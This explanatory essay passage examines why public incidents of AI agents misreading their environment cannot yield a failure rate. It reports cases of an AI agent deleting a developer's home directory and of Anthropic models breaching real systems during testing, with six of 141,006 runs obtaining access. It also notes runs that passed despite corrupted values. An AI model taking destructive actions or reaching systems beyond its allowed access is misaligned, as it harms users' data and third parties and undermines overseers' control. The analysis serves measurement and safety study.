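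Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a case that looks more like an ignored warning but was a programming error. Claude was testing a script meant to refuse dangerous deletions. The test correctly identified the home folder of the developer, Sebastien Guillemot, as dangerous to delete, but the cleanup step then deleted it because it used the same variable name as the test. If both steps ran in one script, as the shared name suggests, the model had no chance to read the warning and respond. Guillemot recovered most of his data from version control and session logs, though he had no daily backup.

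Permissions can also distort feedback. A backup in Wu's system failed for 60 days, and the investigation went through six wrong explanations. The operating system had been denying access to both the backup job and the tools the investigators used to diagnose the problem. Those tools returned empty output, which the system recorded as normal. The repair was to record "access denied" as a different result from finding nothing.

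### Why incidents can't give a rate

It is tempting to conclude from such stories that agents often misread their environment, or, from how few there are, that they rarely do. Neither follows. The number of public incidents can be written as

R = N × m × d

where N is the number of contradictory observations that deployed agents receive, m is the share they misread with harmful results, and d is the share of those cases that become public. Suppose that R is 2 and N is a million. If one harmful case in 1,000 becomes public, m is 0.2%. If one in 100,000 does, m is 20%. Nobody outside the companies knows N, and nobody at all knows d.

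The value of d also depends on the kind of failure. A user soon notices an empty folder, but may never notice a false figure in a report. The failures in Wu's collection went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and a person reading the output caught about 70% of them. The collection can't include failures that nobody has found. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), two of the three real organisations under attack had not detected the activity before Anthropic contacted them.

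An agent can also pass a task when something has gone wrong along the way. In the tests that Panthi and Abdelfattah modelled on Wu's incidents, wrong values spread into later steps in about a fifth of the runs where the researchers could trace them. About two-thirds of those runs still passed.

Entries in incident databases also aren't comparable units. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) combines the deletion of user files with separate security flaws in the same product. Counting this entry as one case of misread feedback would be wrong, as would counting each news story about Gupta's files as a separate case.

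Anthropic's review covered 141,006 runs in which the model could have obtained internet access, and it found breaches in six, or about one in 23,500. That rate counts only discovered breaches in one kind of test. It leaves out runs in which the model mistook a real system for a simulated one but did no harm, and most of the runs may never have given the model a real system to misjudge. To measure how often agents misread feedback, a company would have to sample ordinary runs at random, whether or not anyone had complained, find the observations that contradicted the agent's expectations, and check what the agent did next.
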